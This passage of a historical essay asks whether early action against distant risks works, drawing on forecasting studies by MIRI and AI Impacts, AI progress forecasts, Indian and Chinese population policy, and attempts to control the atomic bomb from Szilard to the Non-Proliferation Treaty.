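The usual explanation is that the VLSI project had a clear industrial target, while the Fifth Generation project committed to one research direction. That commitment did make it harder to change course when ordinary computers improved, but an American programme of the same period suggests that funding more approaches would not have been enough. The Defense Department's Strategic Computing Initiative, which began in 1983 partly in response to Japan, spent about $1 billion on many approaches, including speech recognition, computer vision and a self-driving vehicle. It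 did not produce machine intelligence either (Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, *Strategic Computing*, 2002), although it did help the American parallel-computing industry.

The projects also differed in how far they were from their goals. The VLSI engineers wanted to make existing circuits smaller, and they knew IBM was working on the same problem. But nobody had built anything like an intelligent computer. In *Divided Sun* (1995), the political scientist Scott Callon argued that MITI's high-technology policy broke down as Japanese companies caught up with their American rivals and no longer had a leader to follow. He also found far more conflict among the companies than Japan's reputation for smooth cooperation suggested.

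Money may also explain the difference. The VLSI project spent more than three times as much per year as the Fifth Generation project, and its companies had a reason to use the results because they had paid for much of the work. They were reluctant to put their own money into the Fifth Generation project, perhaps because they already doubted that it would lead to products.

The VLSI project's contribution is uncertain too. Japan's national telephone company ran a separate chip programme in the same years, and the chipmakers were investing heavily on their own. The chipmakers might have overtaken their American competitors without MITI, though probably somewhat later.

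Lee Branstetter and Mariko Sakakibara (2002) studied a larger sample of Japanese government-sponsored consortia, in which those that focused on basic research appeared to be the most effective. This also counts against the simple lesson that governments should choose industrial targets over basic research. The study measured effectiveness by comparing how often companies obtained patents in the relevant technologies before, during and after taking part. Patents don't show whether a product sold, so the Fifth Generation project could have looked better on this measure than it did to the companies that had hoped to make money from it.

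## How well planners foresaw the future they planned for

The planners of Japan's Fifth Generation project did not foresee how fast ordinary computers would improve. Any plan that runs for decades depends on forecasts of this kind. Researchers who review old forecasts often find that the forecaster spotted a real trend but misjudged its speed or consequences. Nobody knows how often this happens, because few long-range forecasts have been precise enough to score.

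### Three forecasters in MIRI's study

In MIRI's 2013 study, Muehlhauser and Sinick asked whether a narrowly aimed action can do predictable good decades later. They thought that if such actions usually lose their effect or backfire, people worried about a distant danger might do better to strengthen institutions that can handle any crisis. Sinick looked most closely at one famous book and two scientists.

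Four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote *The Limits to Growth* (1972) for the Club of Rome, a group of scientists, officials and business people. They built a computer model that linked population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources. They concluded that if growth continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within 100 years, and that population and industry would then probably decline suddenly.

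Much of their argument depends on how exponential growth uses up a fixed stock:

years until the stock runs out = ln(1 + r × s) ÷ r

Here s is the number of years the stock would last at today's rate of use, and r is the yearly growth in use. Known oil reserves would have lasted 31 years at the 1970 rate, but only 20 years if use grew by 3.9 percent a year. With the same growth, five times as much oil would last 50 years, compared with 155 years at the 1970 rate. The book gave the 20-year figure only to illustrate how growth in use shortens the life of known reserves, but critics later quoted it as a prediction that oil would run out by 1992.

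Sinick's *Notes on “The Limits to Growth” and surrounding material* (2013) describes *The Limits to Growth* as a careful book that critics and sympathisers had both misrepresented. The book discusses substitutes for scarce resources at length, and argues that pollution could cause a collapse even if resources were unlimited. Sinick had at first dismissed it without reading it, because its authors were all about 31 or younger and seemed to have forgotten that people find such substitutes. After Muehlhauser asked for a closer look, Sinick read most of the book and reversed that verdict.

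The main forecast of *The Limits to Growth* is still hard to judge. Graham Turner reported in 2008 that 30 years of data matched a scenario in the book that ends in collapse. But the decline in that scenario begins only in the twenty-first century, so the match covers years when almost any forecaster would have expected growth.

In the 1890s the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated how carbon dioxide affects the climate. According to the Zinn Education Project, he did at least 10,000 calculations by hand and concluded that doubling the gas would warm the world by 5 to 6°C. The best current estimate is about 3°C. MIRI considered his estimate surprisingly good for the time, but he was wrong about when warming would come and whether it would be harmful, which mattered more for policy. *Svante Arrhenius is the First to Predict the Possibility of Man-Made Global Warming* recounts that he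 expected significant warming to take about 3,000 years, because he did not foresee how much fossil fuel people would burn. He also expected it to do more good than harm. Anyone who had trusted him and burned extra coal to improve the climate would have made things worse.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned around 1950 that automation would cause unemployment that made the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke". He contacted union leaders, with little result. Sinick's *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* (2013) presents the forecast as naive. American unemployment was around 6 percent when Wiener wrote and around 7 percent in later decades, and Sinick thought Wiener had ignored the way displaced workers move into other jobs. A reader objected that Wiener was describing machines that could do any job an average person could do, and such machines did not exist in 2013.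 Wiener had also given no date, so on this reading his forecast had not failed.

Sinick set several other cases aside after a brief look. One was Norman Rasmussen's 1975 study of nuclear safety, which estimated one damaged reactor core per 20,000 years of reactor operation. The Three Mile Island accident happened after about 500 years of reactor operation. If the estimate had been right, the chance of an accident that early would have been about 2.5 percent, though the study had not covered that type of reactor. Sinick dropped the study because it contained many small technical predictions and few that resembled forecasts about AI. Sinick also set aside efforts meant to help win the Cold War decades later, such as improving mathematics teaching, because they were too hard to connect to the outcome.

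A more promising case was an Indian think tank that the Ford Foundation set up about ten years before the country's 1991 financial crisis. The economist Lant Pritchett said that it seemed to achieve nothing for a decade, then turned out to have influenced most of the people behind India's successful reforms. He put the benefit in the trillions of dollars. Sinick found no source that confirmed the story.

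MIRI drew no confident conclusion, partly because it had few cases and partly because those cases involved so little early action. Almost nobody acted on Arrhenius's forecast, Wiener wrote to a few union officials, and *The Limits to Growth* did not recommend specific policies. These cases are evidence about forecasting, but they can't show whether early action works.

### Scoring 20 early actions

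In a 2020 AI Impacts survey that looked for cases of early action, one researcher spent about half an hour on each of 20 leads and scored them from 0 to 10 on seven criteria. A case scored high if it resembled work on AI risk, whether or not it succeeded.

| Criterion | What a high score means | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Years in advance | People acted long before they expected the threat | 20 |
| Feedback | They had little chance to learn from mistakes | 10 |
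| Complex prediction | The solution depended on a complicated forecast | 5 |
| Novelty | Solutions to older problems were little help | 3 |
| Severity | The threat was grave and global | 2 |
| Scientific concern | Few scientists shared the worry | 2 |
| Specificity | The solution was useful for little else | 2 |

The composite score is a weighted average of seven scores, with weights that total 44. A formula converts years in advance into a score of 2.75 for no warning, 7.1 for ten years and 9.6 for twenty.

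These weights largely decide the ranking. Acting 20 years ahead rather than at the last minute adds 3.1 points (20 × 6.85 ÷ 44), while the best and worst of the leads are only 3.9 points apart. Severity can add at most 0.45 points, so a threat to civilisation barely outranks a local one. If one effort began 20 years ahead with plenty of feedback (a score of 2), another began 10 years ahead with little feedback (a score of 7), and both score 6 on everything else, they tie at 6.7. With equal weights, the second would score higher, by 6.3 to 5.9.

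| Case | Score |
|---|---|
| Leo Szilard's attempts to keep nuclear research from the Nazis (for comparison) | 7.24 |
| Alexander Fleming's warning about antibiotic resistance | 7.11 |
| Open Quantum Safe, a project on encryption that quantum computers can't break | 6.80 |
| The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons | 6.14 |
| Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* | 5.99 |
| The Asilomar conference on genetic engineering (for comparison) | 5.70 |
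| Preparations for Hurricane Katrina | 4.18 |
| The American response to a supposed Soviet lead in missiles | 3.22 |

The average score was 5.6, and none of the 20 leads scored higher than Szilard. That result is uncertain because the scores were very rough. More than half the cases had an upper estimate above Szilard's score.

The top-ranked lead also seems to rest on a mistake. AI Impacts thought Fleming's 1945 warning came more than 20 years before anyone documented bacteria resistant to penicillin, but doctors had reported resistant staphylococci in patients by 1942, and in 1948 these made up more than half the samples at one London hospital. The 20-year figure fits pneumococci, a different kind of bacteria. Scoring the warning as zero years ahead instead of 20 would cut its total to about 4.0, near the bottom of the list.

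The cases least resembled AI risk on two criteria, feedback and years in advance. Feedback scores averaged 3.8, and no case scored above 7. Even people preparing for rare events could learn from similar ones. Swiss planners who fortified the Alps against invasion could watch other countries' wars to see which weapons and tactics worked, and planners in New Orleans could learn from earlier hurricanes.

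AI Impacts gives two readings of this. Feedback may be common, in which case people working on AI safety should expect some too, even if they can't yet see where it will come from. Or AI risk may be a rare exception, because people might have only one chance to bring a very powerful system under control. The survey doesn't show which reading is right, since it contains no clear case of people succeeding or failing without feedback. AI Impacts also scored whether feedback was available, not whether anyone used it, and the people running the malaria campaign had plenty of feedback but ignored much of it.

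### Population control

Forecasts of overpopulation led governments to act on a huge scale, so we can examine both the forecasts and their consequences. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the American biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. He also told a television interviewer that "sometime in the next fifteen years, the end will come".

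World population did keep growing, from about 3.5 billion in 1968 to more than 8 billion today, but Ehrlich was wrong about food. Famines killed many people in the 1970s, but nowhere near hundreds of millions, and India's wheat harvest roughly doubled between 1965 and 1972. Ehrlich's warning can't explain that increase, though some people defend failed warnings by saying they prompted the action that proved them wrong. Plant breeders in Mexico had been working on the new varieties since the 1940s, and India imported 18,000 tonnes of the seed in 1966, two years before the book came out.

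Ehrlich also lost a well-known bet, but the outcome of a single forecast is poor evidence of anyone's judgement. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet him that five metals of Ehrlich's choice would be cheaper by 1990, after inflation, and Simon won. Economists who later replayed the bet over other ten-year periods since 1900 found that Ehrlich would have won most of them.

India had run a family planning programme since 1952. In June 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency and suspended civil liberties, and her son Sanjay pushed for mass sterilisation. State governments set quotas, and officials who missed them could lose pay. Some people had to show a sterilisation certificate to get housing or other benefits, and police rounded up men in some villages. Doctors sterilised about 8.3 million people in the year to March 1977, three times as many as the year before.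 An official inquiry later counted 1,774 deaths linked to the operations.

Indira Gandhi was voted out in March 1977, and sterilisations fell below a million the following year. India's population grew by about 25 percent in the 1970s, the same as in the 1960s. Falling death rates could have hidden a drop in births, but any effect of the sterilisation drive was too small to slow growth noticeably. India's fertility later fell to about two children per woman without another drive on that scale.

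China's leaders introduced their one-child policy in 1979 and 1980. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, in *Just One Child* (2008), traces it partly to Song Jian, a missile scientist who had learned in Europe about population models inspired by the Club of Rome's work. Song's group calculated that China would have more than four billion people by 2080 if women kept having three children each, as they had in 1975. The Club's cautious report, *The Limits to Growth*, thus helped inspire a far more confident forecast and a coercive policy. China's population peaked at about 1.41 billion in 2021.

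Chinese officials have said that birth control policy prevented 400 million births. They assumed that without it the birth rate would have kept falling as slowly as it did in the 1950s and 1960s, and subtracted the actual births. But most of the fall in fertility came before the one-child policy. Chinese women had 5.9 children on average in 1970, 2.63 in 1980 and 1.63 by about 2013, according to figures in Muehlhauser and Sinick's exchange, so three-quarters of the decline took place in the first decade. The government was already pressing couples in the 1970s to marry later and have fewer children. As with Prohibition, the answer depends on which plan is being judged, in this case the 1970s campaign or the one-child policy.

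The sociologists Martin Whyte, Wang Feng and Yong Cai (2015), in *Challenging Myths about China's One-Child Policy*, called the official figure for averted births a myth and argued that economic growth would have lowered fertility anyway, as it did elsewhere in Asia. The demographer Daniel Goodkind (2017) disagreed in *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions*. He compared China with other countries where fertility was falling and estimated that all its birth restrictions since the early 1970s had left it with 360 to 520 million fewer people by 2015. The low estimate uses Vietnam for comparison, and the high one uses 16 countries that critics of the official figure had chosen.

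China began letting all couples have two children in 2016, yet yearly births had roughly halved by 2024. The one-child limit was evidently preventing few births by the time it ended, though it may have mattered much more in the 1980s, when most Chinese people were poor farmers. Its harms, which are less disputed, included forced abortions and sterilisations, and a sex ratio at birth that peaked at about 120 boys for every 100 girls. Sinick guessed that the policy did more harm than good but thought that even a long investigation might not settle the question.

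### Why long-range forecasts are hard to score

Collections of famous forecasts are biased because the forecasts were chosen for how they turned out. RAND's *Can Washington Successfully Prepare for the Future?* (2018) has the same problem, since it lists events that American leaders failed to see coming. In his 1909 inaugural address, President Taft gave no hint of American involvement in a European war. RAND also cites a Pentagon memo by Linton Wells, written in April 2001, five months before the attacks of September 11. Wells wrote of 2010 that "it will be very little like we expect, so we should plan accordingly". These examples show that big surprises happen, but they can't be used to estimate what share of careful forecasts fail.

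Muehlhauser later moved to Open Philanthropy and tried to find that share for forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He concluded that he could learn very little from the existing record.

Many of the forecasts are too vague to judge. In 1964, experts predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. Others are precise but hard to check. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but researchers found no figures for that exact year. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, which makes their success rates hard to interpret. Being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed 50 percent confidence, but a bad one for someone who claimed 90 percent.

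Even an accurate forecast means little without something to compare it with. *The Limits to Growth* forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, and the actual level was about 370, an error of less than 3 percent. Do the Math's *Discovering Limits to Growth* (2011), a blog post by an admirer, calls the agreement remarkably good. But the level was already about 327 when the book came out in 1972, so it overstated the rise by about a quarter. Simply extending the growth of the time, about one part per million a year, would have given 355, so the book was only slightly more accurate than that method.

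The remaining problems limit what anyone could learn from scoring old forecasts. Forecasters had little reason to try hard when nobody planned to check their work. Few studies were designed to show why one method did better than another, and results for one kind of question may not apply to Open Philanthropy's grants. Open Philanthropy commissioned a new study of old long-range forecasts, which ran into several of the same problems.

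The best evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts questions with a fixed set of possible answers, such as whether a country's borders would expand, contract or stay the same. Random guessing would get that question right a third of the time, so Tetlock could tell whether the experts did better. Muehlhauser found that their accuracy fell towards chance over five years, but by less than he had expected. His expectation came from the claim, for which people often cite Tetlock's work, that expert forecasts are little better than chance after that long. Tetlock's 2005 book included only a few ten-year forecasts, since most had not yet come due.

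Tetlock and colleagues published more of the long-range results in 2023. Specialists beat other experts at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons up to 25 years ahead, but not at predicting changes to borders. Both change slowly, which makes them easier to predict than most subjects. How far ahead people can predict therefore seems to depend heavily on the subject.

### Forecasts of AI progress

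AI forecasts are easier to score because many name a test, a number and a date. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of these forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters (the people with the best records on political questions) and the general public were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it.

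| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
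| AI solves a famous open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low. Company leaders were the main group whose forecasts were too high, though only slightly. Todd suggests that when these leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

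Some forecasts did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast in one survey was a FrontierMath score of 40 percent by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7. The same survey was 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. The scenario *AI 2027*, which described AI reaching superhuman ability within about three years, was too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75 percent. But *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

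The misses in the table are related, because one wrong guess about the trend in progress caused errors on many questions. Progress sped up in 2024, and Todd says that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Forecasters were mostly right about the wider economy, expecting little effect on jobs or output by now.

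Ehrlich expected disaster too soon, while Arrhenius and most AI forecasters expected change too late. Planners therefore can't fix their forecasts by always assuming that things will go faster, or slower, than they think. A plan that works only if AI reaches a certain level in a certain year could fail if progress is either faster or slower than expected.

AI may improve forecasting. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions, such as who will win an election. Researchers are still working out how well this carries over to conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Planners need conditional forecasts because they want to know what will happen if they act and if they don't. These forecasts are also the hardest to score, since planners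 either act or don't, and only the forecast for what they did can be checked.

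## The scientists who tried to control the atomic bomb

In the 1930s the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard foresaw the atomic bomb and tried to keep it from Nazi Germany through secrecy, which probably changed little. AI Impacts gave his efforts the highest score of all the cases it rated. After the war, other scientists designed a plan to take the bomb away from national governments, but it failed. In the 1960s diplomats settled for limiting the bomb to a few countries through the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Far fewer countries have the bomb today than American officials once feared, but researchers disagree about how much the treaty contributed.

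### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, while living in London. If an atom that absorbs one neutron breaks up and releases two, those two can break up two more atoms, and so on. About 80 doublings would split every atom in a kilogram of uranium, in roughly a millionth of a second. Szilard didn't yet know which element would behave this way, but he saw that the reaction could have a military use and told few people.

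Leo Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and transferred the patent to the British Navy to keep it secret. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Katja Grace, who was studying the case for MIRI, asked the historian how Szilard had expected a patent to help, since patents normally make inventions public. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which lists Grace's conclusions, he may have wanted either to hide the idea or to interest the military, and the patent did neither.

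In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms by neutrons, and published it almost immediately. Szilard now had a likely element for a chain reaction. He planned to persuade the few physicists who could test it to keep their results secret, so that German scientists would not learn that a bomb was possible, but a bad cold delayed him. Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of a chain reaction independently within about a week.

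Fermi, who was in New York, reluctantly kept quiet. Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused, and in April 1939 published measurements showing that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and the war office started a nuclear project. Grace concludes that the French paper led several governments to begin weapons programmes.

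Ord explains that Fermi and Joliot-Curie wanted to publish discoveries they had worked hard for. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr objected to secrecy on principle, because he thought science had to be open and stand above national disputes. Szilard could only ask scientists not to publish, and one refusal was enough to make a result public.

He had more success later. Fermi withheld his finding that graphite could slow neutrons well enough for a reactor, and another physicist held back an article on the idea of a plutonium bomb. German physicists tested impure graphite, rejected graphite as a result, and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Fermi's result might have corrected their mistake. Grace thinks Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project but may not have mattered, because it fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons.

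Rivals also missed published research. American physicists published their discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, but Soviet scientists found the article only three years later, after spies had told them about plutonium. The Soviet scientists did notice when famous American physicists stopped publishing, and concluded that the United States was working on a bomb.

Grace credits Szilard with several correct predictions, including that a bomb could be thousands of times more powerful than existing ones and could matter in the conflict with Germany. His foresight was most unusual before fission was discovered, when the only other person known to have thought of a neutron chain reaction was the Soviet physicist Lev Landau. In early 1939, leading physicists saw the possibility within weeks of hearing about fission. Szilard was five years ahead of them, but he could do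 little with that lead because nobody had a result worth hiding until 1939.

### The letter to Roosevelt

Once the French had published, Szilard tried to keep the United States from falling behind Germany. He persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Franklin Roosevelt in August 1939. According to the Nuclear Museum, Einstein asked for government support for a large experiment to test whether a chain reaction could sustain itself, and Roosevelt approved the money.

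Physics World's *Leo Szilard* gives the usual view that the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. Grace disagrees. Roosevelt responded by setting up a committee on uranium, but the committee doesn't appear to have caused the later acceleration.

Ord's figures support Grace's claim. The United States spent about $15 million on the bomb in the three years before September 1942 and $1.8 billion in the three years after. Much of the pressure to build it came from Britain, where scientists had worked out how to make a uranium bomb and sent their findings, the MAUD report, to Washington. The head of the American committee filed the report without showing it to his scientists. The Australian physicist Mark Oliphant then flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and he and the American physicist Ernest Lawrence won over the government.

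The letter may still have saved some time, because it helped secure money for the early work on graphite and uranium that led to the first reactor, in Chicago in December 1942. Its purpose was to forestall a German bomb, but Germany never came close to building one. In July 1945 Szilard organised a petition against using the American bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender. About 70 scientists signed it, but President Harry Truman apparently never saw it.

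### How long the secrets lasted

The American army protected the Manhattan Project with fences, censorship and background checks, and put its main laboratory in the desert at Los Alamos. Ord estimates that key ideas still leaked between about two months and two years after each breakthrough. British scientists finished the MAUD report in July 1941, for example, and Soviet intelligence had a summary by September. American chemists isolated plutonium in early 1941, and in March 1943 the Soviets learned that reactors could produce it for use in a bomb. In October 1945, three months after the first test, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave them very detailed information on the design of the plutonium bomb.

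Ord accepts that this record may not be typical, since only the Soviet Union spied so well. It had built large networks before the war, and many of its recruits were Western communists who wanted no payment. It was also an ally at the time, so they did not think they were helping an enemy.

Building a bomb took industrial plants as well as ideas. Research, including all the work at Los Alamos, took about 8 percent of the Manhattan Project's money, while the sites that made uranium-235 and plutonium took about 80 percent. The Soviet Union had to build such plants too, and did not test a bomb until August 1949. Estimates of how much time spying saved it usually range from one to two years. The uranium that Soviet forces found in Germany was nearly as valuable, because it brought forward the first Soviet plutonium reactor by about a year.

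One of the most important secrets was that a bomb could work, because governments were reluctant to spend heavily on something that might fail. The United States revealed it by bombing Hiroshima. After that, anyone who wanted to stop the bomb from spreading had a better chance of controlling mines and factories than knowledge.

### A plan for international ownership

In 1944, before the bomb existed, Bohr urged Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin talks on joint control of the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, report that Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt thinking he had made an impact, but had mostly persuaded the president that he might be a security risk.

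The first detailed plan came in March 1946, in the Acheson-Lilienthal report for the US State Department. The report is named after the two officials who led the committee, but a group of consultants around Oppenheimer did most of the work. They wanted to prevent an arms race while letting every country use nuclear power.

The consultants thought inspection alone would not be enough, because inspectors would have to work out whether each nationally run uranium mine or processing plant secretly served a weapons programme. If only an international body were allowed to run them, finding a national mine or plant would be enough to prove a violation. The report therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own the mines and every plant that could make bomb material.

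Countries could still run power stations under licence. The Authority would supply them with "denatured" fuel that was supposed to be useless for weapons, although making such fuel later turned out to be technically impossible. It would also spread its own plants across several countries, so that no country would have a decisive lead if the scheme collapsed and governments seized whatever was on their soil.

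Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report, and changed it. He opened the talks on June 14, 1946 by saying, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a rival plan.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's plan |
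|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines and refineries | The Authority owns them | Private companies can run them under licence or inspection | No international ownership |
| Plants that can make bomb material | The Authority owns them | The Authority owns or manages them | Countries keep them and promise not to make weapons |
| Punishment for violations | Left open | "Immediate, swift, and sure", with no veto | Each country's own laws apply, and the veto remains |
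| American bombs | The United States gives them up in the final stage | The same, but a survey of Soviet resources comes first | The United States destroys them within three months |

Much of the public argument was about the veto, which allows any permanent member of the UN Security Council to block a decision. Baruch wanted to abolish it for nuclear violations. Critics, including Acheson, pointed out that this would achieve little, because the only real penalty for a great power was the threat of war, and other countries could go to war whatever the Council decided. But Baruch had stressed this demand so much in public that he could hardly compromise on it.

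The order of the steps in Baruch's plan mattered more. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, said the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its uranium reserves and of its scientific progress. The plan asked it to give up both at the start. The United States could then withdraw, having learned a great deal and given up very little, and could keep making bombs in the meantime.

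In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, an online essay, says the haggling continued until the Soviet test of 1949. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952, and in 1957 governments set up a much weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Los Alamos National Laboratory sees the plan's legacy in today's nuclear safeguards, which include the international inspection proposed in 1946 but not the international ownership.

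### Whether another offer could have worked

Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) studied these talks for RAND in *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance*. They concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025). If that was the main reason, fairer terms might have succeeded.

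Zaidi and Dafoe think several other causes would have been enough to defeat the plan. Stalin had committed himself after August 1945 to building a bomb, did not seem to fear an arms race, and opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Gromyko said 40 years later that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". That is a participant's recollection, but it fits the fact that work on the Soviet bomb continued throughout the talks.

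Inspection posed another problem, which changing the terms could not easily remove. The United States would trust an agreement only if inspectors could look almost anywhere in the Soviet Union, but they would then also have found the Soviet nuclear sites, which American planners knew too little about to bomb. Soviet leaders had reason to worry, because some American generals and journalists favoured a preventive war. Even the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, known as a pacifist, called for the United States to threaten one.

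American support for the plan was also shallow. *The Baruch Plan*, a House Foreign Affairs Committee study from the early 1970s, describes the plan as a serious attempt, while the historian Shane Maddock has suggested it was an obvious propaganda ploy. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the administration had lost what hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda. Many officials saw no need to give anything up because they expected the American monopoly to last. One war plan assumed the monopoly would probably hold until 1956. The government's science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, which was much closer to the truth.

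The scientists who might have pressed for a better offer spent much of 1946 fighting to put America's own nuclear programme under civilian rather than military control, and largely won that August. Zaidi and Dafoe think this fight divided the scientists and left them less time to work on international control.

Historians can establish from the archives what each side proposed, what American officials said to one another and how few bombs the United States had (13 at the end of 1947). They know much less about the Soviet side, where Stalin made the decisions himself. They can't learn from any archive how he would have answered an offer that nobody made, such as one in which the United States stopped producing bombs on the first day and opened its plants at the same time as the Soviet Union. The negotiations also happened only once, so researchers can't compare them with similar talks under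 other leaders. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two equally powerful sides. That seems likely, given Stalin's commitment to the bomb, but they acknowledge relying on thin Soviet sources.

### The Pugwash conferences

By 1955 both superpowers had hydrogen bombs, and Russell had turned to persuasion. He and Einstein issued a manifesto calling on scientists to meet and discuss the danger. In 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, Szilard among them, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The conferences that followed were meant to reduce the risk of nuclear war by letting scientists from both blocs talk privately. The scientists spoke for themselves but could take ideas home to their governments.

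In 1962 Soviet and American scientists at a Pugwash meeting in London suggested sealed automatic stations that could detect underground nuclear tests, which would reduce the need for foreign inspectors. That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the proposal and offered to accept three stations. But the two governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow as well. The treaty they signed in 1963 banned tests everywhere except underground, so it needed no stations and was not the agreement the scientists had wanted.

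The conferences may have done more to bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. At a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964, American scientists argued that such defences would only lead each side to build more missiles. Soviet scientists at first rejected the idea, and as late as 1967 their prime minister still described missile defences as harmless. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), credits such contacts with helping to change Soviet policy. But the enormous cost of defences that might not work could also have led both governments to the same treaty. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

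Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. The prize shows that the Nobel committee valued Pugwash's work, but it is not evidence that the conferences prevented a war.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had a narrower aim than the Baruch Plan. It let the five countries that had already tested a bomb keep their weapons in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament. Every other member agreed not to build a bomb and to accept IAEA inspections, and could get help with nuclear power.

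Boudreaux and colleagues argue, according to Hatz, that the treaty became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union were each vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading further. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* likewise describes a tacit partnership between them. These accounts help explain why the two countries could agree in 1968 but not in 1946, though they don't show whether the treaty worked.

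People who think it worked usually compare the outcome with earlier fears. In 1963, when four countries had the bomb, the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, listed eight more that might have it by 1973.

| Country on McNamara's list | What happened |
|---|---|
| China | Tested a bomb in 1964 |
| Israel | Had weapons by the late 1960s, but has never confirmed it |
| India | Tested a nuclear device in 1974 |
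| South Africa | Built six bombs, then dismantled them around 1990 |
| Sweden | Gave up its weapons programme in the 1960s |
| Australia, Japan and West Germany | Never built a bomb |

If every country on McNamara's list had built the bomb, 12 countries would have had it in 1973. Only six did, and nine do today. Pakistan and North Korea, which later built bombs, were not on the list.

But this comparison assumes that the countries on McNamara's list would have built a bomb without the treaty, and the list may have been too long. He expected the cost of a bomb to fall, perhaps to a fifth of its previous level, which would have let many more countries afford one. The treaty also doesn't explain every country's restraint, since Sweden had largely abandoned its programme before the treaty took effect in 1970. Australia, Japan and West Germany joined the treaty but were also under American military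 protection, so either could explain why they didn't build a bomb.

South Korea and Taiwan provide some evidence of American influence. Both worked towards a bomb in the 1970s and stopped under pressure from the United States, which they depended on for their defence. Taiwan did this work while it was a member of the treaty, so membership alone was not enough to prevent it. The treaty may still have helped, because its inspections made secret work easier to notice and the United States could object that a promise had been broken.

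Other researchers emphasise that most governments never wanted a bomb, because it would have cost a great deal, alarmed their neighbours and put foreign trade at risk. If so, many of the treaty's members gave up something they did not want. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to adjust for the kinds of country that join, and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The adjustment can only cover differences that researchers can measure, but the result suggests that the treaty did more than record existing intentions.

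India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first test. The treaty's promise of disarmament has had mixed results. The world's stock of nuclear weapons grew for almost two decades after 1968, to about 70,000 in 1986, and then fell to around 12,000, mostly because the Cold War ended and the two largest nuclear powers made separate agreements. Glaser (2025) reports in *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies* that the number of weapons is now rising for the first time since the Cold War ended.

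## Technologies that were held back

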